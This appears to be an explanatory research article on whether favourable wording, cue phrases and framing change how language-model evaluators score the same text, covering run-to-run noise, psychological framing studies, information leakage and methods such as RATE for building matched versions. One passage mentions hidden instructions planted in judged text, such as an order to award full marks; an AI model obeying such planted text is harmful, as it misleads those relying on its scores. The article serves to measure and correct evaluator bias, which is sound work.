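# Whether favourable wording changes how large language models evaluate the same text

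## How wording can enter a language model's evaluation

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. That text can be an instruction, so people use these models not only to write but also to mark essays, review research papers, grade other models' answers and recommend products. A model used to judge in this way is an *evaluator*. Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and developers use it to rank models, compile public leaderboards and supply the reward signal for training new models.

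*Favourable wording* presents content in a better light without adding evidence for it. A confident tone, praise or a positive description can do this. An evaluator that responded only to content would give the same verdict with or without such wording. To test whether a real evaluator does this, a tester writes *matched versions*, which are two or more versions of one text meant to differ only in the wording under test. The tester then measures the *wording shift*, the average change in score or choice between them.

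### What goes in and what comes out

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents an evaluator's input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q is the question and R is the response being judged. The instruction often contains a rubric, a list of what deserves marks. When the evaluator judges an essay or a research paper, R is the document, and there may be no separate question. Software joins the parts into a single text, the prompt. The model processes the whole prompt together, without isolating the rubric from the document, so a change of wording in any part can in principle change the result.

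A language model's evaluation usually takes one of three forms. For an absolute score, the model rates one text on a scale, such as 1 to 10. For a pairwise choice, it picks the better of two texts and is sometimes allowed to declare a tie. For a yes/no verdict, it accepts or rejects a text.

Ye and colleagues use pairwise choice for most of their tests, arguing that context easily sways scores given without a reference answer. But Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two small OpenAI models picked winners between closely matched answers when asked which was better, even though they scored the answers almost equally. Across 29 pairs, average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other. Favourable wording could presumably decide a comparison even if its effect were too small to show in a score, so a result in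 one format may not hold in the other.

### Why the same input gets different scores

A language model may score the same essay 7 on one run and 8 on the next, mainly because of sampling. The model produces its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less likely tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

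In practice, identical requests often still produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to how servers group requests. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions and depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks higher.

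*Run-to-run noise* is the variation in scores when a tester submits the identical input repeatedly. Yagubyan put each pair of answers to each model 50 times and computed a flip rate, the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict. If a model favours one answer in 43 runs and the other in 7, the flip rate is 7/50, or 14%. The average was 13.6%. The median question had a flip rate of only 4% or 6%, depending on the model, but 28% of questions exceeded 20% and one reached 56%. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between runs, which probably both raised the average, so some of the flipping may be sensitivity to order rather than pure noise.

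On other tasks, repeated scores vary by quite different amounts. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports five repeated scores for each of 30 items at three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of an item's repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The order of the items by average score stayed much the same, but this was easy to achieve because the items came from three widely separated levels. Repeated scores varied little in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), where recent models, including the GPT-5.4 family, scored one criterion per request. Agreement between a model's repeated scores ranged from 0.886 to 0.969 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Agreement with human raters, on a related measure, was only 0.56 to 0.75.

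An evaluator can therefore be consistent and still be wrong. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines bias in an evaluator as a systematic, non-random tendency that pulls its assessments away from an objective standard. Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces noise but not bias. Because of that noise, one changed score between two matched versions is weak evidence of bias. Ye and colleagues write that a differing verdict indicates bias, which is too strong a claim for any single item, but they also repeat the judgement with nothing altered, which gives a baseline for how often verdicts change anyway.

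### Four places for a favourable word

A user might prompt a language model to rate the evidence in this short report from 1 to 10: "In three trials the filter removed 80% of the lead from tap water. It may do as well in ordinary kitchens." Favourable wording can enter the evaluation at four points.

| Place | Example of the change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the text | "It may do as well" becomes "It will clearly do as well" | The question and the earlier conversation |
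| Attached to the text | The words "Professionally refined" stand above the report | Every word of the report |
| In the question or rubric | "Rate the evidence" becomes "Rate how strong the evidence is" | The report and anything attached to it |
| Earlier in the conversation | A previous message about something else contains "excellent" and "trustworthy" | The report and the question |

The change inside the text replaces a *hedge* ("may"), which weakens the certainty a claim expresses, with a *booster* ("clearly"), which strengthens it. Both versions describe the same three trials. Tone can also shift without either device. Ye and colleagues give the example of a false claim, that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, rewritten to open with "Regrettably" and lament the cruelty of reality. The claim is equally false in both versions.

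"Professionally refined" is a *cue phrase*, a short added phrase with positive or negative associations. Ye and colleagues test something similar by showing the evaluator that an answer has been refined. In their illustration, a refined answer gets 7 points alone and 8 when it appears with the original answer and the refining step. Attached wording is practical for testers because it leaves the judged text unchanged.

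Ye and colleagues' notation covers changes to the response and to the instruction. An instruction can favour one side without mentioning quality directly; one of their examples inserts the statement that 90% of people believe the first answer is better. In a conversation, wording can also enter through earlier messages, which a chat system normally sends to the model again along with the newest one.

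Three other problems often turn up in the same experiments. Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. With one of Yagubyan's two models, the answer placed first in the prompt won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. Hidden instructions are commands to the evaluator planted in the text being judged, such as an order to award full marks. When they work, they do so by giving the model a new task rather than by making the content sound better.

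### Framing and priming in people

The terms for these effects come from psychology. People apply them loosely to language models, so it helps to know the human experiments in some detail.

*Framing* means presenting the same facts or the same question in positive or negative terms. In the classic example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved is 200 either way, and 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third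 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for less than the one before. People therefore tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses.

This experiment is a loose model for an evaluator's score, because the positive frame moved people towards a safe option rather than improving their opinion of one fixed thing. Levin and Gaeth (1988) provide a closer precedent in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*. They asked consumers to rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The two labels describe the same meat, though a buyer may learn something from the seller's choice between them. Consumers rated the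 "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference shrank when they tasted it. Levin and Gaeth suggest that people average the label with whatever else they know, so an informative experience dilutes the label's influence. If evaluators did something similar, wording would matter most where the text gives them little else to go on, but that is a guess that would need testing on evaluators themselves.

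In *Associative effects of information framing*, Levin (1987) found that "percent lean" called up more favourable associations than "percent fat", and proposed that the wording affects judgement through these associations. This makes framing similar to *priming*, in which words encountered earlier influence how a person or a model processes or judges a later item.

In the best-known demonstration of word priming, *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters, one above the other, and asked them to press "yes" if both were real words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as BREAD and BUTTER, and 940 for unassociated pairs such as BREAD and DOCTOR. Meyer and Schvaneveldt had made the unassociated pairs by reshuffling the words of the associated ones, so easier words cannot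 explain the 85-millisecond difference. Both strings appeared at once, but the researchers supposed that people normally read the top one first. The usual explanation for the faster responses is that activating one concept in memory partly activates related concepts, which then need less input to be recognised.

This result has held up very well. In *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages and again found faster responses to related words, with some variation between languages. Seeing "bread" helps people recognise "butter" faster, but these experiments don't show that it makes them think better of butter.

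Social priming is the much bolder claim that incidental words change what people go on to do. In the standard example, from 1996, students walked more slowly after encountering words related to old age. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat such findings using the original methods. Of the 18 attempts that included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was effectively zero (0.002 standard deviations). Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and concluded that the effect is real and survives statistical correction for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction can reliably make up for failures that went unpublished. Their reply is hard to dismiss, given that no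 independent team succeeded.

Calling an effect "priming" is not by itself evidence that a kind word early in a conversation will raise a later score. Word-recognition priming studies measure a different outcome, and the evidence for social priming is weak even in humans.

### Direction and size

The old-age priming research also shows the risk of tracking an effect's direction while paying little attention to its size, as social psychologists did. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that a comparison published in 1998 had already found an effect of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. The researchers interpreted this weak result as the discovery of a special condition. The blog estimates that properly pooling the studies available by 2012 would have left a range from a slight effect in the wrong direction to a very large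 one in the right direction.

Research on language models can similarly go wrong by stopping once it finds that something changed. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including framing, using 30,000 test cases. Each test case paired a control prompt with a version altered to provoke the bias. They found each bias in at least some models, and they think models likely pick up these biases from human text and human feedback during training. This makes an effect of favourable wording plausible, but the study doesn't measure how large that effect is when a model acts as an evaluator, and its scenarios involved managers' decisions rather than marking or reviewing.

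The evidence needs to show whether favourable wording changes an evaluator's verdicts by more than run-to-run noise, and if so, in which direction and by how much. Ye and colleagues' main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same after a change, so it doesn't show direction. Suppose a confident rewrite of 100 papers turns 10 rejections into acceptances and 8 acceptances into rejections. The robustness rate is 82%, and the net gain is two acceptances. If all 18 changed verdicts had gone from rejection to acceptance, the rate would still be 82%, but the rewrite would have gained 18 acceptances and lost none.

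## When two wordings carry the same information

A tester who finds that a confident rewrite gained 18 acceptances still has to decide whether those acceptances were mistakes. Many tests take the answer for granted, relying on an argument like this:

1. The two versions have the same content.
2. Texts with the same content deserve the same score.
3. The wording caused the evaluator to score them differently.
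4. Therefore the evaluator is biased.

Lai and colleagues build this argument into their definition of "refinement-aware bias", which an evaluator has if it rates identical content differently when a label describes the text as revised or polished by experts. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) instead defines bias as influence from factors "unrelated to the true quality of the answer". The two definitions can conflict when a label truthfully reports that an expert checked an answer. The answer itself is identical with or without the label, so rating it differently is bias under the first definition, but it may not be under the second, because the label is related to quality.

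### Where the argument can fail

It is hard to reword a text without changing its information. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas in ways meant to preserve the facts, and found that models changed their decisions 28.6% of the time on average. One of their illustrations changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". This removes the post's harmfulness, which is probably the most important fact in deciding whether to censor it. A language model gave the rewrites high average marks for preserving facts, so such a check doesn't guarantee that two versions carry the same information.

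In the same study, ordinary paraphrases with no intended slant flipped 18% to 22% of decisions, so a tester can't attribute every changed verdict to the slant of the new wording. Rewrites that stressed a particular value flipped 36% to 47%, depending on which of three small open models made the decisions. Rewrites that made the consequences more vivid flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did, although they more often produced large swings in the model's probabilities.

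In decision research, the claim that equivalent texts deserve equal scores is called description invariance. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that it rests on the unstated assumptions that there is a single best verdict and that the choice of wording conveys nothing relevant.

An example adapted from theirs shows how a rubric can fail to determine a single best verdict. Suppose a rubric weights originality two to three times as heavily as clarity, without giving an exact weight. Paper A gets 5 for both. Paper B gets 4 for originality and 7.5 for clarity. If originality counts double, B wins by 15.5 to 15. If it counts triple, A wins by 20 to 19.5. The rubric doesn't rank these papers, so if a change of wording changes which paper is chosen, neither verdict violates the rubric.

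This defence works better for a shopper than for an evaluator, because a shopper choosing between two hats has no duty to be consistent. An evaluator that settles every close call in favour of the more confident author adds a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Over a thousand papers, that is unfair to cautious authors, even if each verdict is defensible alone. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices which are harmless separately can be harmful in combination, though their example involves gambles.

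### What a choice of words can reveal

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) challenge the assumption that the choice of wording conveys nothing relevant. Two sentences are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is, as with "the cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty". They are *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers don't choose at random, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns both how much water is in the cup and that the speaker preferred that wording. Sher and McKenzie call this extra content *information leakage*.

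Sher and McKenzie's later chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, gives the formal version. Let C be a background fact that matters to the listener, and let "A" and "B" be the two available sentences. If speakers are more likely to choose "A" when C is true, so that P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then Bayes' theorem implies P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"), which means that hearing "A" should make the listener more confident of C than hearing "B" would.

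In one experiment, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. Hidden weights made unexpected results common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with a mostly white die reported how often it came up *black*, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

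Suppose a listener knows these figures but hasn't seen the die, and thinks it equally likely to be mostly white or mostly black. If she hears "black three times out of six", the probability that it is mostly white rises to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears "white three times out of six", it falls to 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two sentences describe the same rolls, but it would be odd to call her biased for drawing different conclusions from each.

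Favourable descriptions leak information in a similar way. An older experiment found that people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie told participants about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with the same record in both cases, and asked them to describe the team to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to report the record as a success rate when the team was brilliant. Describing a team by its successes is therefore some evidence that the team is better.

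Listeners pick up on these habits, apparently without noticing. In another experiment, researchers gave participants a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then put "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on a marked spot. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full.

Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. Students rated a basketball player's value at 4.93 out of 10 if he "made 40% of his shots" and 3.42 if he "missed 60%". Other students read one of these sentences and guessed how a typical player performs. Their guesses averaged 42% of shots made after the "made" sentence and 49% after the "missed" one. The researchers then gave each guess to another student, along with a neutral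 description of the player that included both percentages. These students rated him 5.50 if their guess came from the "made" group and 4.46 if it came from the "missed" group, reproducing much of the original difference even though they had all read the same description.

The account's proponents acknowledge some of its limits. Leong and colleagues can't rule out that pleasant associations, Levin's proposed explanation for "lean" beef, also contribute. McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has shown that wording leaks relevant information in choices between a safe option and a gamble, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Both options in that problem get the same positive or negative wording, so it is unclear why the wording would make one more attractive than the other.

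Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people, and the results only partly fit the leakage account. If listeners were reasoning about the speaker's choice of wording, a speaker with little freedom to choose should have little influence. Restricting that freedom reduced the framing effect only some of the time, whereas making the speaker and the listener competitors reduced it consistently. People apparently discount a competitor's words more readily than words the speaker did not choose. Leakage probably explains part of the human effect, so a tester needs to consider it but can't use it to excuse every shift.

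### Four pairs of wordings

Whether an evaluator should respond to a change in wording depends on what the change conveys, who chose the words and what else the evaluator can see. Four kinds of change, ordered from least to most added information, show how much the right response can vary.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked language models to choose between two matched products. One product's card included the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences are nearly equivalent, though a buyer could also give the product away instead of keeping or returning it.

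An independent reviewer who mentions returns may have noticed that they are high. A seller will nearly always prefer "keep", whether the product is good or bad, so "keep" on a seller's card reveals almost nothing. "Returns" would be more surprising, but its meaning would be unclear, since it could reflect candour or a legal requirement. In this test, the evaluator can also see both cards and work out that the rates are identical, so it should choose each product about half the time and accept no higher price for the first. The models did accept a higher price. If the evaluator saw a single card from an independent reviewer and didn't know the usual return rate, a small shift in its evaluation would be defensible.

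In the report on three trials of a water filter, "It may do as well in ordinary kitchens" and "It will clearly do as well" are different claims. The author might have hedged because of something the report omits, such as the use of unusually cold water in the trials. Or the author might be describing only what three trials can support, in which case "clearly" exaggerates.

An evaluator rating the strength of the three trials should give the hedged and confident versions the same score. If it is rating whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, the confident version deserves a lower score. A tester who accepts only identical scores would penalise an evaluator for marking down an overstatement. The hedge is harder to dismiss when it reports a doubt that the reader can't check, because deleting it removes evidence.

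Praise such as "professionally refined" or "excellent" should not change an essay's score. The author of a bad essay can add these words as easily as the author of a good one, and they describe qualities that an evaluator can look for in the essay itself. If professional refinement improved the prose, the evaluator can already see the improvement in the essay.

Buecheler and colleagues' mildest sales phrase, "A popular choice", is a borderline case. They class it as weak social proof, meaning evidence from other people's behaviour, but it includes no number or source. A well-informed evaluator should give it very little weight when it comes from the seller, and more when it comes from a shop that ranks products by actual sales.

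Favourable wording sometimes adds a factual claim, such as "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" in a description of headphones. If the claim is true, it is evidence of quality, and an evaluator that can't try the headphones has reason to use it. How much weight it deserves depends on how honest sellers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of good products and 10% of poor ones reach 10,000 customers. An evaluator that starts at even odds and believes the claim should put the chance that the product is good at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If half the sellers who fall short make the claim anyway, it appears on 65% of good products and 55% of poor ones, and the chance is only about 54%.

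Some shift is therefore correct here, and only its size can be wrong. Buecheler and colleagues likewise state that influence alone doesn't show irrational bias. Their measurements for such claims combine the effects of information and presentation.

"Validated by an expert" gives the evaluator information when it can't check the answer itself. When it can, the phrase should add little, and a visible mistake should count for more than any endorsement. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* warns of an evaluator that prefers an answer citing non-existent telecoms standards to a correct answer with no citations. That preference would be an error because the citations, though they look like added information, are false.

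### Whether favourable wording predicts quality

An evaluator might still have a reason to prefer confident or enthusiastic texts if they are generally better. Research on promotional language in science gives this idea some support. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the full text of tens of thousands of funded and unfunded grant applications. A summary from their university, *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (Kellogg Insight, 2024), reports that a little hype can help win funding and quotes the view that such language also matters for "actually conveying the merits of good ideas". *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues) found that promotional abstracts predicted more citations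 across more than 130,000 papers in *PNAS*, *Science* and *Nature*.

Grants and citations are imperfect measures of quality, since the enthusiastic wording may itself have persuaded reviewers and readers. The association between such wording and success also differs in direction between fields. Zhao, Zhang and Peng, in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, counted uses of 135 promotional words in 2.7 million US patent applications and found a negative association with evaluation outcomes. An evaluator that learned from scientific papers to treat enthusiasm as a good sign would be wrong to do the same with patents.

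Even if confident wording reliably correlates with soundness, an evaluator that can see all the evidence shouldn't rate two versions of a paper differently when only the wording differs. Let Q stand for "this paper is sound", W for confident wording and E for the evidence in the paper. The correlation means that P(Q | W) is higher than P(Q). But an evaluator that has read the paper needs P(Q | E, W), which equals P(Q | E) if the wording reveals nothing beyond the evidence. Similarly, a surveyor who has inspected a house's beams shouldn't raise her opinion of them because someone repaints the door, even if freshly painted houses are in better repair on average.

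People behave somewhat like this surveyor. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues gave 364 people a basketball quiz and asked them to rate a player who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. The fitted difference in ratings between the two wordings was 2.27 points on a ten-point scale for people who got every quiz question wrong, and 0.56 for those who got them all right. Basketball knowledge made no difference to how the same people responded to "85% survive" and "15% die", so the experts weren't immune to framing in general. However, in an unplanned analysis, the pattern appeared only among women. Men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

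Language models don't reliably follow this pattern. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The difference in choices between the positive and negative wordings usually shrank, but it fell within the study's 10-point threshold in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive. This evidence is only suggestive about evaluators, because the task was a choice between risks, the models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and extra facts help only if they supply what the model had been guessing from the wording.

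Whether the evidence is "fully visible" also depends on the kind of text. A proof contains all the evidence needed to judge it. A research paper leaves out abandoned analyses and much of the raw data, so its author's tone could in principle reveal something about them, and a product card leaves out nearly everything. Sometimes the evidence is visible but too hard for the model to assess. Relying on tone may then give its best guess, but a tester should still conclude that the model can't do the task, because the person relying on the score wanted the evidence assessed. Such guesses also get worse once writers learn that sounding confident raises their scores.

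### How the task changes the standard

Some questions have a correct answer that doesn't depend on wording. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tests framing on simple numerical comparisons where the correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal". If a loaded phrase changes a model's answer from right to wrong, the tester has found an error without needing a theory of when two wordings are equivalent. Checking a proof is the same kind of task, because a proof's validity depends on its steps and not on whether the prose is triumphant or flat.

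Wording is part of what an evaluator judges when the task is to rate clarity, persuasiveness or suitability for an audience. A more confident advertisement may be more persuasive, and a polite reply to a complaint is better than a curt one. It would then be a mistake to give both versions the same score.

Most real rubrics mix the two. Suppose clarity counts for 20% of an overall mark out of 10, and a rewrite deserves one extra point for clarity. The overall mark should rise by 0.2. If it rises by 0.8, the other 0.6 is unjustified under the rubric. Scoring each criterion separately makes this spillover easier to find, since a clearer sentence is no reason to raise the score for evidence.

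People disagree about when wording should affect a judgement, so testers can't rely on a standard that everyone would accept. McKenzie and colleagues asked people whether a patient should be influenced by a doctor's choice between "80% of patients cured" and "20% of patients remain sick", and showed them a pie chart to make clear that the two were equivalent. Just over half thought that being influenced was in her interest. Kahneman and Tversky eventually left the decision maker to judge which differences in a description justify different choices. For an automated evaluator, the natural person to judge this is whoever relies on its scores, and they should decide before seeing the results.

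### Deciding whether a shift is an error

1. Write down what the score is supposed to measure. If that includes style, say how far a change of style may move it, and score the other criteria separately.
2. List what a reader could learn from one version but not the other. Include anything the writer's choice of words suggests, given who the writer is and what they want.
3. Cross out whatever the evaluator can already see or check for itself. If nothing is left and style doesn't count, the expected shift is zero.
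4. If something is left, decide which way it should move the score and roughly how far. For an unsupported "clearly", the answer may be downwards.
5. Compare the measured shift with that expectation, allowing for run-to-run noise and for the effect of a neutral paraphrase. Call the excess an error. If the fourth step gave no clear expectation, report that the evaluator is sensitive to the wording and leave the word "bias" out.

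## Building matched versions and measuring the shift

After deciding how far a change of wording should move the score, a tester has to make the versions, check that they differ only as intended, and compare the difference in scores with how much the evaluator's scores vary on identical text. A mistake at any of these stages can produce a convincing but false shift, or hide a real one.

### Ways to make the versions

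Of the ways to build matched versions, inserting a fixed phrase changes the least. A script can put "Professionally refined" above every essay without changing the essays. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, made four of their seven types of cue this way, so differences between the answers can't explain the shifts they found for those four. The phrase also makes the prompt longer, though, and an evaluator may respond to the mere presence of an extra remark. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found an example with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. A sentence giving an answer's author a social identity, such as "refugee", changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, and a neutral note, "software engineer", changed 4.

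In a pairwise choice, the tester also has to decide which answer gets the phrase. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to one of two answers, and the typical decision model became less likely to choose the answer with the citation. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Adding citations only to the worse answers would have made a strong bias look like good judgement. The tester should put the phrase on each answer in turn and show each pair in both orders.

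Swapping single words, such as "will" for "may", keeps the length and sentence structure nearly the same, but the new word usually differs from the old one in several ways. "Invariably" is more certain than "often", but it is also longer, rarer and more formal. Edits that aren't meant to change the meaning can also affect a model's verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation to short texts and asked four models which of two people, if either, each text supported. At a realistic level of damage, the three types of error combined changed 1.8% of the most robust model's verdicts and 12.3% of the least robust model's.

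Changing the tone of a whole document usually means asking a language model to rewrite it. A good instruction specifies what to change and what to preserve. For example, to make a text more concise, *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) tells the rewriting model to remove redundancy but keep the claims, sentiment and numbers. Models follow such instructions imperfectly. In *RATE* (2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of various texts. GPT-4o turned "popular choices" into "unpopular choices", which changed the claim as well. It also answered some questions instead of rewriting them, until the researchers told it not to.

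A reader can spot errors like these, but small improvements are harder to notice, because a model that rewrites text to change its tone also tends to correct spelling and tidy the formatting. If the evaluator scores tidy text higher, the rewritten version gains points unrelated to its tone.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) is a method for removing the effect of this tidying. Reber and colleagues developed it for reward models, which give each response a single score that developers use to train other models. It works equally well for an evaluator that gives numerical scores.

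The method estimates the *average treatment effect*, a standard quantity in the study of cause and effect:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

X is the prompt, and R is the score. Y(1) is a response with the attribute under test, such as a positive tone, and Y(0) is the same response without it. E means the average over all the texts. If Y(1) and Y(0) differ only in that attribute, the average treatment effect is the wording shift.

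The difficulty is that only one of the two responses exists. Comparing naturally positive texts with naturally negative ones doesn't solve this, because angry reviewers may also make more typos. Comparing each text with its own rewrite removes the differences between authors, but the original still has its typos and the rewrite doesn't. RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite back to the original tone and compares the two rewritten texts. For a negative original y, the estimate is

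R(positive rewrite of y) − R(negative rewrite of that positive rewrite).

For a positive original, the tester makes the negative rewrite first and then the positive one. The tester still subtracts the negative score from the positive. The average of these differences over all the texts estimates the average treatment effect (ATE).

Suppose a negative text full of typos scores 2.0, its positive rewrite scores 3.5, and the rewrite back to negative scores 2.6. The RATE estimate of the effect of positive tone is the difference between the two rewrites, 0.9 points. Comparing the original with its positive rewrite would give 1.5 points, but 0.6 of that comes from off-target changes such as corrected typos, which also raised the score of the rewritten negative text.

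The table adds three of Reber and colleagues' examples. The scores come from different models, so they are comparable only within a row. Each effect is the score with the attribute minus the score without it.

| Text and attribute | Original | Rewrite | Rewritten back | Effect from one rewrite | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented text: positive tone | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
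| Film review with typos: starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Reply about "task rabbit": positive tone | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Description of a degree: positive tone | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.070 |

The film review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the opening vowel as asked but also corrected the spelling, so comparing the original with a single rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points. The original "task rabbit" reply was a question about what the term meant. The positive rewrite was an explanation of the term, and it remained an explanation when rewritten back to negative. RATE therefore compares two explanations, which is fairer than comparing a question with an explanation.

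The method fails on the degree example, where the negative rewrite changed what a degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable" to do. Only the negative version contains this new claim, so the change in meaning does not cancel out, and RATE counts the whole difference as an effect of tone.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They describe a response by its tone W, the features Z that rewriting never alters (such as topic), and the features ξ that rewriting may alter by accident (such as spelling).

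1. *The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.* Positive and negative rewrites must draw ξ from the same distribution. The degree example violates this, and so would a model that wrote longer texts whenever it was asked to be positive.
2. *The accidental changes add the same amount to the score whatever the tone.* Formally, the score is a sum of two parts, R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ).

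The proof starts from the expected difference between the two rewritten texts, which is (R₁(1, Z) + E[R₂(ξ)]) − (R₁(0, Z) + E[R₂(ξ)]). The R₂ terms are equal by the first assumption, so they cancel and leave the effect of tone. If only one text is rewritten, one of the R₂ terms belongs to the untouched original, so the result also includes the effect of the tidying.

The second assumption would fail for the invented text if typos lowered the score by 0.6 points in a negative version but by 1.0 in a positive one. A positive version with all the typos left in would then score 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, so a positive tone would add only 0.5 to the text as its author wrote it. RATE would still give 0.9, which is correct only for the cleaned-up text.

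Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case with a known answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model whose scores should not depend on the first letter. As they added more typos, both the simple comparison and the single-rewrite estimate showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate correctly stayed near zero. On ordinary data, RATE also gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did, so part of the "length bias" reported in reward models may come from how researchers measured it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

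A tester can get much the same protection by having one model rewrite every original into both a favourable and an unfavourable version. The accidental changes then affect both versions, and the comparison relies on the same two assumptions. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with confident and hedged versions of research papers.

### Controls

Even when a rewrite is perfect, the evaluator may be responding to the fact that the text changed rather than to its favourable meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with medical exam questions. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of one model's answers, and swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9%, so the second figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. Three kinds of control help to separate the effect of favourable meaning from the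 effect of changing the text at all.

A neutral sentence of equal length is the natural control for an inserted phrase. If the test phrase is "Professionally refined", the control might be "Received last Tuesday". As a control, Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of medical cases. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that evaluate edited images, similarly compares many of its cues with a sham cue. When a phrase has several parts, the tester can add them in stages. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests answers with no note, with a note that the answer is a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the combined effect of the attempt number and the score.

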